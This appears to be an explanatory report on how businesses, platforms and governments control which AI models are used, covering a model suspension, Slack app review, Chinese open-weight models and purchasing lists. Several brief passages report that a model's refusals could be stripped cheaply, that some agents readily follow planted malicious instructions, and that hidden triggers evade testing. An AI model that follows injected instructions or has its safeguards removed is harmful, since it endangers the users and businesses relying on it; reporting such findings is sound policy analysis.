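Opus 4.8 was the obvious substitute in June because the order didn't cover it and customers already had a contract with Anthropic. But a backup from the same developer doesn't help if a restriction targets the developer, as when the Pentagon barred defense contractors from using Anthropic's models on government contracts. A model from another developer protects against both kinds of restriction. The customer has to approve the data terms and adapt its prompts to that model in advance, because this work could easily take longer than the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable.

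The customer can keep testing the backup model by sending it a small share of real requests. An app that handles two million requests a month could send it 1% of them, or 20,000. If the backup failed once in every thousand requests, someone checking the answers would find about 20 failures a month.

App makers that switch models may also have to wait for Slack to approve a corrected marketplace listing. If the maker of the meeting-notes app had named Fable 5 in its listing, it would have had to switch models on Friday night to keep the app running, which would have made the listing wrong. Slack can take up to six weeks to review changes to a published app, more than twice as long as the suspension lasted. Unless Slack treated the new model name as a small text edit, the app could have gone back to Fable 5 before Slack approved the switch.

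Version pinning prevents an operator from moving a customer to a newer version that the customer hasn't tested, but a pinned model still stops working when the operator withdraws it. Pinning also doesn't stop the safeguards around the model from changing. A customer that had pinned Fable 5 before the suspension would still have been subject to the new classifier in July. After such a change, the customer needs to run its own tests again, even if the model's name and version are the same.

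The customer's contract should also cover what happens when a model becomes unavailable. For planned retirements, the customer can ask for a minimum notice period, such as the six months that AWS gave for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. No supplier could have given advance notice of the June order, so for emergencies the customer needs the supplier to promise to tell it within hours, name a replacement model, and refund prepaid fees if nothing suitable is available. Alex Szabo, the founder of TeakCharge, gave similar advice in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026), telling businesses to plan a second model into the contract.

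Some customers may also need to know who is using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running for Americans.

The contract should also cover the model's return. Fable 5 came back on different commercial terms. Subscribers could use it within their normal limits only until July 7, and after that they needed usage credits. McCann warned that the model wouldn't work at all for accounts that hadn't activated the credits. An employer that had waited out the suspension could have lost access again because nobody had changed a billing setting.

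## Internal apps and self-hosted models that no marketplace reviews

A platform can review and delist only what is listed on its marketplace. A business can also build an app for its own staff, buy access from a model's developer or run a model itself, all of which are ordinary ways to use AI that don't require a public listing.

### The ways around listing review

| Route | Platform's review | What the platform still controls |
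|---|---|---|
| Internal Slack app | None | The app's permissions, its tokens and how fast it can read messages |
| Custom Teams app | None by Microsoft; the employer's administrator approves it | The identity that the app uses to sign in |
| Private Google Workspace app | None | The app's credentials for reading Workspace data |
| Apple custom app for one business | Apple's normal App Review | Distribution and updates |
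| Apple in-house app | None | The certificate that lets the app run |
| Direct API key | None, because no marketplace takes part | Nothing; the model's developer controls access |
| Model imported into a cloud account | A check that the files will run | The machines and the account |
| Weights on the company's own machines | None | Nothing |

Slack doesn't review internal apps, but many of its rules apply to them. It reserves the right to act against any app that a customer's users develop. Its developer policy covers all software that uses Slack's APIs, so Slack can revoke an internal app's tokens. Taken literally, the policy's ban on training language models would forbid an employer from using an internal app to train a model on its staff's messages.

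An accident in 2025 showed that Slack can disrupt these apps. On September 26, a faulty software change limited how fast internal apps could read conversations, and affected apps returned errors for about three hours (Slack, *Trouble with custom apps*, 2025). Slack could presumably impose such a limit on purpose in an emergency. But it can't see which model an internal app calls, so it would have to stop apps that use safe models along with those that use dangerous ones.

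In Microsoft Teams, an employee can submit a custom app to the company's private store, where an administrator decides whether to publish it. Google lets a company publish an app to its own staff without Google's review. Both platforms can still cut off an app's access to their data, and both let the employer's administrators block it first.

Apple offers businesses two ways to distribute apps privately. A software company can make a custom app for particular business customers, but the app still goes through App Review. Large organizations can instead join a program that lets them install in-house apps on employees' devices without review. These apps need a certificate from Apple. In January 2019, Apple revoked Facebook's certificate after Facebook had used it to distribute a data-collecting app to the public, and Facebook's internal iPhone apps stopped working too.

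A programmer with an API key from a model developer or a reseller can connect an internal app to a model in minutes, and the collaboration suite can detect only the app, not the model it uses.

Cloud customers can also bring their own models. Amazon Bedrock, for example, lets customers import weights from several supported model families and use the resulting model through Bedrock. The import fails if the files don't fit a supported design, but this check doesn't test whether the model is safe. An employer that has approved "models in Bedrock" may not realize that this includes models its own programmers have altered.

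### How many apps are internal

Slack and its owner have published figures that give a rough idea of how few apps have a public listing.

| Date | Listed apps | Apps used in a week |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | About 1,000 | More than 155,000, most of them internal |
| September 2019 | More than 1,800 | More than 500,000 built by customers |
| June 2026 for listed apps; undated for weekly use | More than 2,600 | More than 1.7 million |

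The 2017 figures come from Fortune (2017) and the 2019 figures from Slack. In the last row, the number of listed apps comes from Slack's *Platform newsletter June 2026* (2026) and the number in weekly use from Salesforce. Since 2017, the number of listed apps has grown 2.6 times and the number in use about 11 times.

If every listed app counts once, listed apps make up about 0.15% of the 1.7 million. The true share may be higher, because Salesforce may count an app again for each customer that installs it. App counts also don't measure use. One listed app can serve thousands of companies, while an internal app may only post a lunch menu, and many internal apps don't call an AI model at all. The figures show that Slack reviews very few of the apps on its platform, but not what share of AI requests goes unreviewed.

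### Slack's limits on unlisted apps

Slack has tried to extend its review to unlisted apps that software companies sell to many customers. In December 2024, it changed its developer policy to say that apps "intended for commercial distribution at scale" should go through review, but it didn't define "at scale". It also prohibited developers with a listed app from offering the same customers an unlisted version that breaks the marketplace guidelines. Without that rule, a developer could submit a modest app for review and sell a more intrusive one privately.

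In May 2025, Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* made the marketplace the only appropriate channel for commercial apps, including "templatized" custom apps. A vendor supplies these by giving each customer instructions for creating an app that connects to the vendor's product. The customer appears to have built an internal app, but it runs on the vendor's servers.

Slack also slowed down unlisted commercial apps. According to Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), new installations of these apps can request a channel's history once a minute and receive at most 15 messages each time. Internal apps can make at least 50 requests a minute and receive up to 1,000 messages each time. An internal app could therefore copy a channel of 100,000 messages in about two minutes, while an unlisted commercial app would need more than four and a half days. The same limits apply to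 reading the replies in a thread.

These limits would hardly affect an unlisted version of the meeting-notes app if it read one transcript at a time. They mainly affect AI search products, which copy a company's messages into an index to answer questions about them.

#### The security reason

Slack says it designed these functions to help an app read a comment or a thread, but that an unvetted app could use them to extract large amounts of sensitive conversation. It later told users on Reddit that the growth of AI agents had led to heavy use of the functions for bulk extraction. Limiting speed does address that risk, because an attacker who took over an unlisted app could steal messages only slowly, which would give the employer more time to notice.

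Slack exempted internal apps from the speed limits it placed on commercial apps because employers build internal apps to use their own data. The distinction is reasonable but incomplete, since an internal app can send the same messages to an outside model as fast as a commercial app could before the limits.

#### The objection from rivals

Slack sells its own AI search, so its security rules also restrict its competitors. Slack's developer policy prohibits apps that "replicate or compete with" its core products.

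The new terms bar apps from keeping long-term copies or indexes of data from Slack's API. The most prominent objection came from Glean, which makes a tool for searching a company's documents and messages. Glean told customers that the terms would make it harder for them to use their own data with the AI platform of their choice (Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025)). McLaughlin and Palazzolo, in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data*, reported that the block applied even when customers gave permission.

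The objection is stronger against the ban on copies than against the speed limits. A commercial app can avoid the speed limits by passing review, but the ban on copies applies even to reviewed apps, so a lack of vetting can't be the reason for it. Slack also argues that its access controls may not be applied to a copy kept elsewhere, so an employee could be shown messages from a private channel. That risk is real, though a careful search company could check permissions before showing a result.

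*Buyer beware* (Abbott, 2025) argued that Slack could have warned customers about unreviewed apps and let workspace owners approve them. Abbott works for Zulip, a competing chat service. The proposal would leave the choice with the employer, whose data is at risk, but an owner who approves an app can't see what happens to the messages afterward. Abbott also wrote that the limits effectively block internal tools, but Slack's notice exempts them.

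Slack does offer rivals another way to reach messages. Its Real-time Search API, generally available since February 2026, lets an app query Slack without copying the data (Slack (2026)). According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, only listed and internal apps can use it. An administrator must approve the app, and users must agree before it searches their private conversations. Apps that use this API depend on Slack's search to choose the messages their models receive, which a company selling better search may not accept.

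Slack hasn't shut out every competing assistant. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an AI teammate that works inside Slack. Constantin (2026) reports in *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor* that some Salesforce employees worried Claude Tag competed directly with the company's products.

#### What still gets through

The limits did push at least one company toward review. Dust, which makes AI assistants, stopped copying Slack data for new customers, split its app in two to meet the new requirements and worked with Slack to get a listing.

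Slack had planned to apply the limits to older installations in September 2025 and then in March 2026, but later dropped the plan. An employer that installed an unlisted app before May 29, 2025 can still use it at full speed without any review. Templated apps are also hard to catch because each one looks like an internal app. Slack would have to notice that apps in many workspaces were sending messages to the same vendor, which is difficult if the vendor uses different servers for each customer.

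### The House committees' report on Chinese models

Slack can see that an internal app exists, but when a company downloads a model's weights, there may be no outside record of how it uses them. Two committees of the US House of Representatives ran into this problem when they investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. Committee chairman John Moolenaar released the report on November 20, 2026, with Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the Committee on Homeland Security. Both are Republicans, and the report is their case for action, not a bipartisan finding.

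Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading open-model repository over the previous year. Downloads are a weak measure of business use because a company can download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers, while an automated test may download the same files every night.

The committees' evidence from three companies is more specific, but it doesn't show how common such use is, because the committees chose the companies as illustrations.

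| Company | How it uses Chinese models | What made the use hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen handle about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls | It runs them on US servers and pays no Chinese developer |
| DoorDash | It has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run | It pays no Chinese developer, and at least one model sits inside a larger system |
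| Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor | It built its main model, Composer 2, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 | It sells the model under its own name |

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said publicly in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, and the chairmen gave the remark as their main reason for concern (Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026)). But the scale of that use became clear only after investigators asked. Since Airbnb and DoorDash pay no Chinese developer, a study of spending on Chinese models would have missed both companies. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China (IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)).

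Cursor's case is the most relevant to other businesses because they buy its product. The committees said the Chinese base model became public only after an independent developer identified it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Anysphere's own technical report also names Kimi K2.5. Before the base model was known, an employer that prohibited Moonshot's models could have approved Composer 2 without realizing it was making an exception.

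Anysphere told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", but the report gives no decision or timetable. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. When CNBC asked for comment, Airbnb declined and DoorDash, Cursor and its owner SpaceX didn't respond, so the public knows the companies' explanations mainly through the chairmen's account.

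In their July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen acknowledged that companies choose these models for their competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026)). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, was harsher, telling Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to cut their initial costs.

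Marketplace review might not have changed any of this. Microsoft and Amazon list Chinese models in their catalogs, and Airbnb's US service providers could include a company that does the same. Even if a platform had reviewed Qwen or Kimi, it would not have known what a customer later built from a downloaded copy.

#### Knowing what is running

In one group of the report's 12 recommendations, headed "Know What Is Running", the chairmen want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and their origins. They also propose keeping Chinese models out of some government and infrastructure work. The Trump administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)).

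A bill of materials for Composer 2 would list Kimi K2.5 as the base model and Anysphere as the company that trained it further. One for the meeting-notes app would list the open-weight model, the reseller and the cloud host. If researchers discovered a fault in a model, an employer could then use these lists to find every affected product instead of writing to each supplier.

A bill of materials is only as reliable as what each supplier discloses. The House Committee on Homeland Security notes in the report's foreword that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. An app maker that bought such a model might unknowingly pass on a false bill of materials. Fingerprinting can help expose some undeclared models, but further training may change a model's answers enough to weaken the match.

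The bill of materials also needs to identify the exact version of the weights, because an altered copy of a model could appear under the same name as the original. The committees cited an assessment of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. According to the assessment, someone could cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

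### How much of a company's AI use review can reach

No platform publishes the share of a typical company's AI requests that is covered by listing review. The table uses an invented company to show how to calculate it. Each request is counted once, and the internal apps are assumed to call models outside the reviewed catalog.

| Route | Share of requests | Platform reviews something | Platform reviews the model |
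|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed catalog models | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Community models in the catalog | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Listed apps | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Internal apps | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct APIs | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-hosted models | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **40%** | **30%** |

Review covers 40% of this company's requests, or 30% if reviewers of listed apps don't examine the model, which is mostly the case today. Community models count as unreviewed in the table even if their files were scanned, because file scans don't test behavior. If a third of the internal apps' requests went to reviewed catalog models instead, the totals would rise to 45% and 35%.

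The effect on harm also depends on how well the review works. If all routes have the same failure rate to begin with, then

reduction in failures = share of requests covered × share of failures that review prevents.

A review that covered 30% of requests and prevented half the failures among them would reduce the company's total failures by 15%. If platforms extended the same model review to community models and listed apps, it would cover 60% of requests and reduce total failures by 30%. The other 40% of requests never go through a public listing, so a listing review wouldn't cover them.

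Stricter review could also shrink its own coverage. If it led the company to move a third of its reviewed catalog use to self-hosted models, coverage would fall from 30% to 20%. The review would then have to prevent 75% of failures in the use it covers, instead of 50%, to achieve the same 15% reduction in total failures.

Failure rates probably differ, though assuming they are equal is convenient. Mistakes also cost more on some requests than on others. If the company's internal apps pay suppliers while its catalog models summarize newsletters, most of the possible loss comes from the 60% of requests that no platform has reviewed.

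### An employer's own list of permitted models

To control every route in that table, the employer needs a list of permitted models and a way to enforce it on each route.

A useful entry on the list names the model's exact version, the company that runs it, the data it may receive and the date of its next test. An entry that says only "gpt-oss-120b" would be too vague, because it would permit both of Microsoft's listings. For a self-hosted model, the entry should include a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

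#### Cloud policy rules

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all let administrators turn the list into rules that the cloud enforces automatically. The employer should apply the rules to the whole organization, because a rule set on one project does not cover the others.

These rules work only in accounts that the employer controls, and a programmer can open another account with a company credit card. Even in a controlled account, a rule about catalog models may not stop someone from renting an ordinary virtual machine and loading weights onto it. The employer needs separate rules on who may import models or rent machines with AI chips, and those rules will sometimes hinder legitimate work.

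#### App approval

Slack, Teams and Google Workspace let administrators require approval before staff install an app. Before approving an app, an employer can ask which model it calls, who runs that model and how the app maker will report a change. The employer can ask its own programmers the same questions when they propose an internal app.

Approval covers only the app, so the app maker can still change the model on its server afterward. A contract can require notice of a change, but the employer may never learn of a breach. Staff can also use a rejected app through its website.

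#### Network controls

For direct APIs, the employer can set up a gateway, a server that all the company's AI requests must pass through. The gateway holds the API keys, so programmers never need their own. It checks the model named in each request against the list, records the request, and either forwards or refuses it. The company's firewall blocks direct connections to known model suppliers.

The firewall can't block a supplier that nobody has added to it, and new resellers appear often. It also can't block requests from an employee's phone on a mobile network, or those that the meeting-notes app sends from its maker's server. The gateway checks only the declared name, so it wouldn't stop a supplier that substitutes a cheaper model.

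Blocking model repositories makes it harder to download weights, but an employee can still get them from another site or inside a software package. Once the weights are on a laptop, the model can run without a network connection.

#### An inventory

A company can compare the list with an inventory of the models it actually uses. It can build the inventory from cloud bills, expense claims, gateway records, searches for API keys and model files, and suppliers' answers about their products.

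DoorDash's answers to the House committees show that a large company can inventory its AI models, and also how an inventory can leave some out. DoorDash counted only model families that cost at least $5,000 to run, so the 25 it reported exclude any cheaper ones. A small model that reads job applications on one manager's laptop might cost almost nothing and still do serious harm. An inventory also goes out of date as soon as someone deploys a new model, and it may list a renamed model under the wrong developer.

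#### Using the controls together

At the invented company, cloud policy rules would cover the 50% of requests that go to catalog models. App approval would cover the 25% that come from listed and internal apps, and the gateway would cover the 15% that use direct APIs. The company would rely on the inventory and on restrictions on its own machines for the 10% that go to self-hosted models.

| Control | Share of requests it mainly covers | Largest leak |
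|---|---|---|
| Cloud policy rules | 50% | Accounts outside the employer's control |
| App approval | 25% | A change of model after approval |
| Network gateway | 15% | Personal devices and unknown resellers |
| Inventory and machine restrictions | 10% | Renamed, cheap or newly installed models |

The employer therefore has some control over all the requests in the calculation, while platform review covers 40% of them. But a small company could block every model outside its list and still have no good way to test models and decide which belong on it, so it would probably copy its cloud provider's choices.

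An employer also has to plan for taking a model off the list. DoorDash told the committees that it could stop most of its uses of Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months. If the inventory records which systems depend on each model, the employer can block the model at once where it is easy to remove and set a deadline for the other systems, rather than discovering those dependencies when something stops working.

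## When governments act through platforms

A government can limit which AI models thousands of companies use by telling a handful of platforms what they may carry, whereas an employer's list of permitted models binds only one company.

A government that objects to a model would normally start with the developer, but that is difficult if the developer is abroad. DeepSeek had no office in the European Union when its app became popular in January 2025, and it told Italy's data protection authority that European law didn't apply to it. A regulator could fine such a company but would struggle to collect the money. But Apple and Google have staff, assets and large businesses in Europe. Together they control most phone app installation outside China, and either can take down an app within hours.

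The platform is also a convenient target because it may earn almost nothing from a foreign developer's app, so it has little reason to contest a weak or unlawful request. A government doesn't need platforms if the developer is within its reach and the model is closed. In June 2026, one letter to Anthropic was enough to take Fable 5 away from every customer.

### China's duty on app stores

China requires app stores to check AI apps before listing them. Its provisions on "deep synthesis", a legal term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video, took effect in January 2023. Under Article 13, a store must verify that such an app has completed any required security assessment and government filing. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend its service or remove it.

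The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and three other agencies added to this duty in the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025. Article 7 requires stores to ask each developer, at listing, whether the app offers AI generation. If it does, the store must check the developer's materials on labeling. Developers must attach a label that users can notice and, in files, a hidden one that includes the provider's name or code. Article 7 doesn't require stores to generate content and check whether the labels appear.

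The stores' job is manageable because the government does the harder work of reviewing AI services. Under China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company must undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator, CAC, before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. CAC had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024. Since April 2024, it has also required apps to display the name and filing number of the model they use. A store can check that number against a public list, whereas Slack has no such list and accepts "OpenAI" as the name of a model.

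China also publishes a pass mark for models, unlike the three US cloud catalogs. A 2024 technical document from its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out the tests for the security assessment. Reviewers sample at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Testing 1,000 answers is enough to reveal quite rare failures, but a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in a sample that size.

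"Bad" has a broad meaning here. The standard covers discrimination and violations of privacy, but the first category on its list of risks is content that violates "core socialist values". The check therefore keeps out any model that produces uncensored answers about Chinese politics, as well as careless developers.

Apple acted on the interim measures shortly before they took effect in August 2023, removing many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store, reportedly more than 100, and telling developers that they lacked the required permits. In 2025 CAC ran a campaign against misuse of AI, with unfiled services among its targets. It announced in June that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, agents and the "mini-programs" that run inside other apps. These counts are evidence that enforcement removes products, but not that the remaining products make fewer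 mistakes.

The largest gap for businesses is that the interim measures don't apply to a company that uses generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese manufacturer could run an unfiled model for its own staff, much as an American one could with an internal Slack app. A filing also generally covers a named service, so an app could presumably keep its filing number while its supplier replaced the underlying model.

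### Requests to remove the DeepSeek app

European and South Korean regulators had no standing duty of this kind to rely on when DeepSeek's app arrived. They worried mainly about the personal data it sent to China and took three different approaches in the first half of 2025.

| Authority | What it did | What happened to the app | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority, the Garante | Questioned DeepSeek on January 28, then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data | It disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on January 29, before the order | The Garante had set no end date for its order |
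| South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission | Recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app while it fixed its privacy practices | New downloads stopped on February 15 | Downloads had resumed on April 28 |
| Berlin's data protection commissioner | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content on June 27 | Neither company announced a removal | The app apparently remained available |

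Apple and Google didn't explain why DeepSeek's app disappeared from their Italian stores, and DeepSeek may have withdrawn it. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued its order on January 30 after DeepSeek gave a reply it considered completely inadequate. DeepSeek's website reportedly still worked in Italy, so the app's disappearance mainly prevented new installations.

South Korea got the most useful result, because its regulator used the suspension to bargain with the developer. DeepSeek had appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. In April the commission reported that the app had sent users' prompts without their consent to a Chinese cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it had stopped doing so and revised its privacy policy. New downloads resumed after 72 days. Existing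 users could use the app throughout, though the commission advised them not to enter personal information.

On May 6, Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to remove its app from German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. When it did none of these, she reported the app to Apple and Google under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a host of illegal content. The companies had to review her notice promptly but did not have to agree with it. A store that wrongly ignores such a notice can lose its protection from liability if the illegality should have been obvious. But the lawfulness of an app's data transfers is seldom obvious to app store operators, which may explain why her notice had no visible effect.

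None of these measures restricted the model's weights. Anyone in Rome, Seoul or Berlin could still download R1 from Hugging Face, and Microsoft and Amazon had both put it in their catalogs. A German company that ran R1 on its own machines avoided the privacy problem behind the complaints, because it sent no prompts to DeepSeek. App stores were a sensible place to address the app's heavy data collection, but they would have been a poor place to address a fault in the model, since businesses could still get it elsewhere.

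Foreign developers will sometimes cooperate with a regulator without a platform's help. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek gave users enough warning that its models can invent facts. It closed the investigation around the end of the year, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings.

### US pressure on companies that host Chinese models

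The US government has considered going further and restricting the models themselves. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published in July 2026, describes four proposals from the previous year. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and separately drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. Two security offices considered an official warning to discourage American companies from using the models, and the White House considered an executive order on hosting them. Officials who wanted to keep regulation light stopped all four.

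#### The shelved order on hosting

The proposed order would have allowed US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. This would have reversed the usual contract, in which the host gives no warranty on the model. AWS, for example, sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock today without one.

A cloud provider could promise to pay for a breach, but it couldn't honestly guarantee against one, because no test can rule out a hidden trigger. The requirement could therefore have worked as a ban for any provider that took it literally. The liability alone might have deterred the others, since a single breach could cost a provider far more than it earned from the customer.

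Axios' account leaves open who would have counted as a host. If the term covered only companies that serve others, Airbnb could have kept running Qwen for itself, and the order would have encouraged more companies to do the same. If it covered Airbnb too, the government would have needed a way to find out which models private companies were running.

#### Kimi K3

The proposals regained support after July 17, 2026, when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which can rival the leading US models on some tasks. Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, according to VOA (2026).

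K3 is unusually exposed to pressure on cloud providers because of its size. Even at four bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. That would take at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, while gpt-oss-120b can run on one. Analysts told VOA that most companies would struggle to run K3 themselves, which would make Microsoft, Amazon and Google its main route to business customers abroad. Companies can run a small Qwen model on one machine without going through a cloud provider.

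Moonshot was soon negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue they earned from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report from late August. The talks were at an early stage, and an agreement could have been the first large revenue-sharing deal between a Chinese AI company and a major US cloud provider.

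On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and three other Chinese developers in a joint advisory. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies accused the six of copying abilities from US models on an industrial scale, and alleged that Moonshot had extracted millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT. The advisory was about how the developers had built their models, so it gave a cloud provider a reason to be wary of Moonshot as a business partner but little help in judging whether K3 was safe for customers.

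Amazon proceeded despite the advisory. By September 21, less than two weeks later, K3 was available on Bedrock and the revenue-sharing arrangement had taken effect, according to Lü (2026), in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*. Moonshot was still in talks with other foreign clouds. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* reports that Moonshot's share of the revenue depends on how much customers use the model.

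That arrangement could make Moonshot easier to hold to account. Unlike most developers of open-weight models, Moonshot now has income to lose, and a cloud provider could write a contract allowing it to withhold payment if Moonshot hid a known fault. Neither report says that Amazon did this.

#### What the government has done since

The administration has stopped short of a general ban. Its voluntary framework for testing new models expressly leaves open models unrestricted after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration had also held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List to avoid friction with Beijing, even though a government panel had approved the additions.

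In November the government acted on chips instead. The Commerce Department issued rules on AI chip sales to data centers abroad, which *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes as a large increase in scrutiny. The rules also restrict Chinese companies' rental of computing power in third countries, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). On November 24 the department added seven companies to the Entity List over suspected chip smuggling. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba among them, but not Moonshot or DeepSeek.

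These measures may slow the development of future Chinese models, but they don't stop an American business from using the current ones, whether through a catalog or by downloading them.

Government pressure can still work without a rule. One of Axios' sources described the real process as "slower and more durable" than a ban, and pointed to purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public campaigns against companies that use Chinese models. Anysphere's plan to explore phasing out such models, which it attributed to "geopolitical risk", fits that description. But a company that drops a model for this reason does not learn whether the model was dangerous, and it has no decision to appeal.

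#### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction point first to security tests. In an evaluation by NIST, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than US models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. In a jailbreak test, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic reports both figures in *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026), but cautions that they apply only to the versions tested.

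Lawmakers also fear dependence on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee, in the joint report on companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, compares these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The analogy works for a model built deep into a product, like the one that DoorDash said could take six months to replace. It is weaker for a model behind an API, which a programmer can often replace in days.

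If Moonshot did copy Fable through distillation, as alleged, a cloud that shares revenue with Moonshot is helping it profit from the copying. That is a reason to sanction Moonshot, but whether Moonshot paid Anthropic for the answers makes no difference to customers' safety.

#### The case for open models

The opposing case is mainly about cost and competition. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, gives the example of Lindy.ai, a San Francisco startup that makes AI assistants. The company was spending more on Anthropic's models than on the salaries of over two dozen employees. Its founder, Flo Crivello, told NPR that moving to DeepSeek V4 had cut the cost of running its models to a tenth. The magazine had good reason to choose a flattering example, but the House committees also named low cost as one reason American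 companies choose Chinese models.

In July, 179 founders and companies asked the White House to preserve access to open models, including foreign ones, and to adopt safeguards aimed at specific risks. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others made a similar appeal on July 24. These companies have commercial interests in the issue. For example, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft sells several Chinese open models directly in Foundry.

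David Sacks, who still advises the White House from outside, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Anthropic didn't sign the July 24 letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said three days later that the company opposed a blanket ban. According to TechRepublic, he favored controls based on what a model can do and how easily people could misuse it.

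Amodei's approach fits the security evidence better than a rule based on nationality. A platform can test any model for a tendency to follow hidden instructions. Grok 4 did very badly in such a test, and a rule about Chinese models would not have covered it. Nationality matters more for a backdoor that no test can find, because the customer then has to trust the developer and consider what its government might demand. This risk is a good reason to keep some models out of power stations and military systems, but a poor reason to stop a startup from using them to sort its emails.

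### Government purchasing lists

Governments are also customers, and they keep lists of products that their agencies may buy. The US General Services Administration (GSA) runs the largest federal list, the Multiple Award Schedule, as well as USAi, a site where agencies can try AI models. A government can remove a model from its own lists without regulating anyone else. In 2026 the US government excluded an American developer and a Chinese developer this way.

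#### Anthropic

The dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms. The company allowed national security agencies to use Claude but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" within three days, and it refused. On March 3 he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. This chronology comes from the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). GSA had dropped Anthropic from its schedule and from USAi in late February, before Hegseth's determination.

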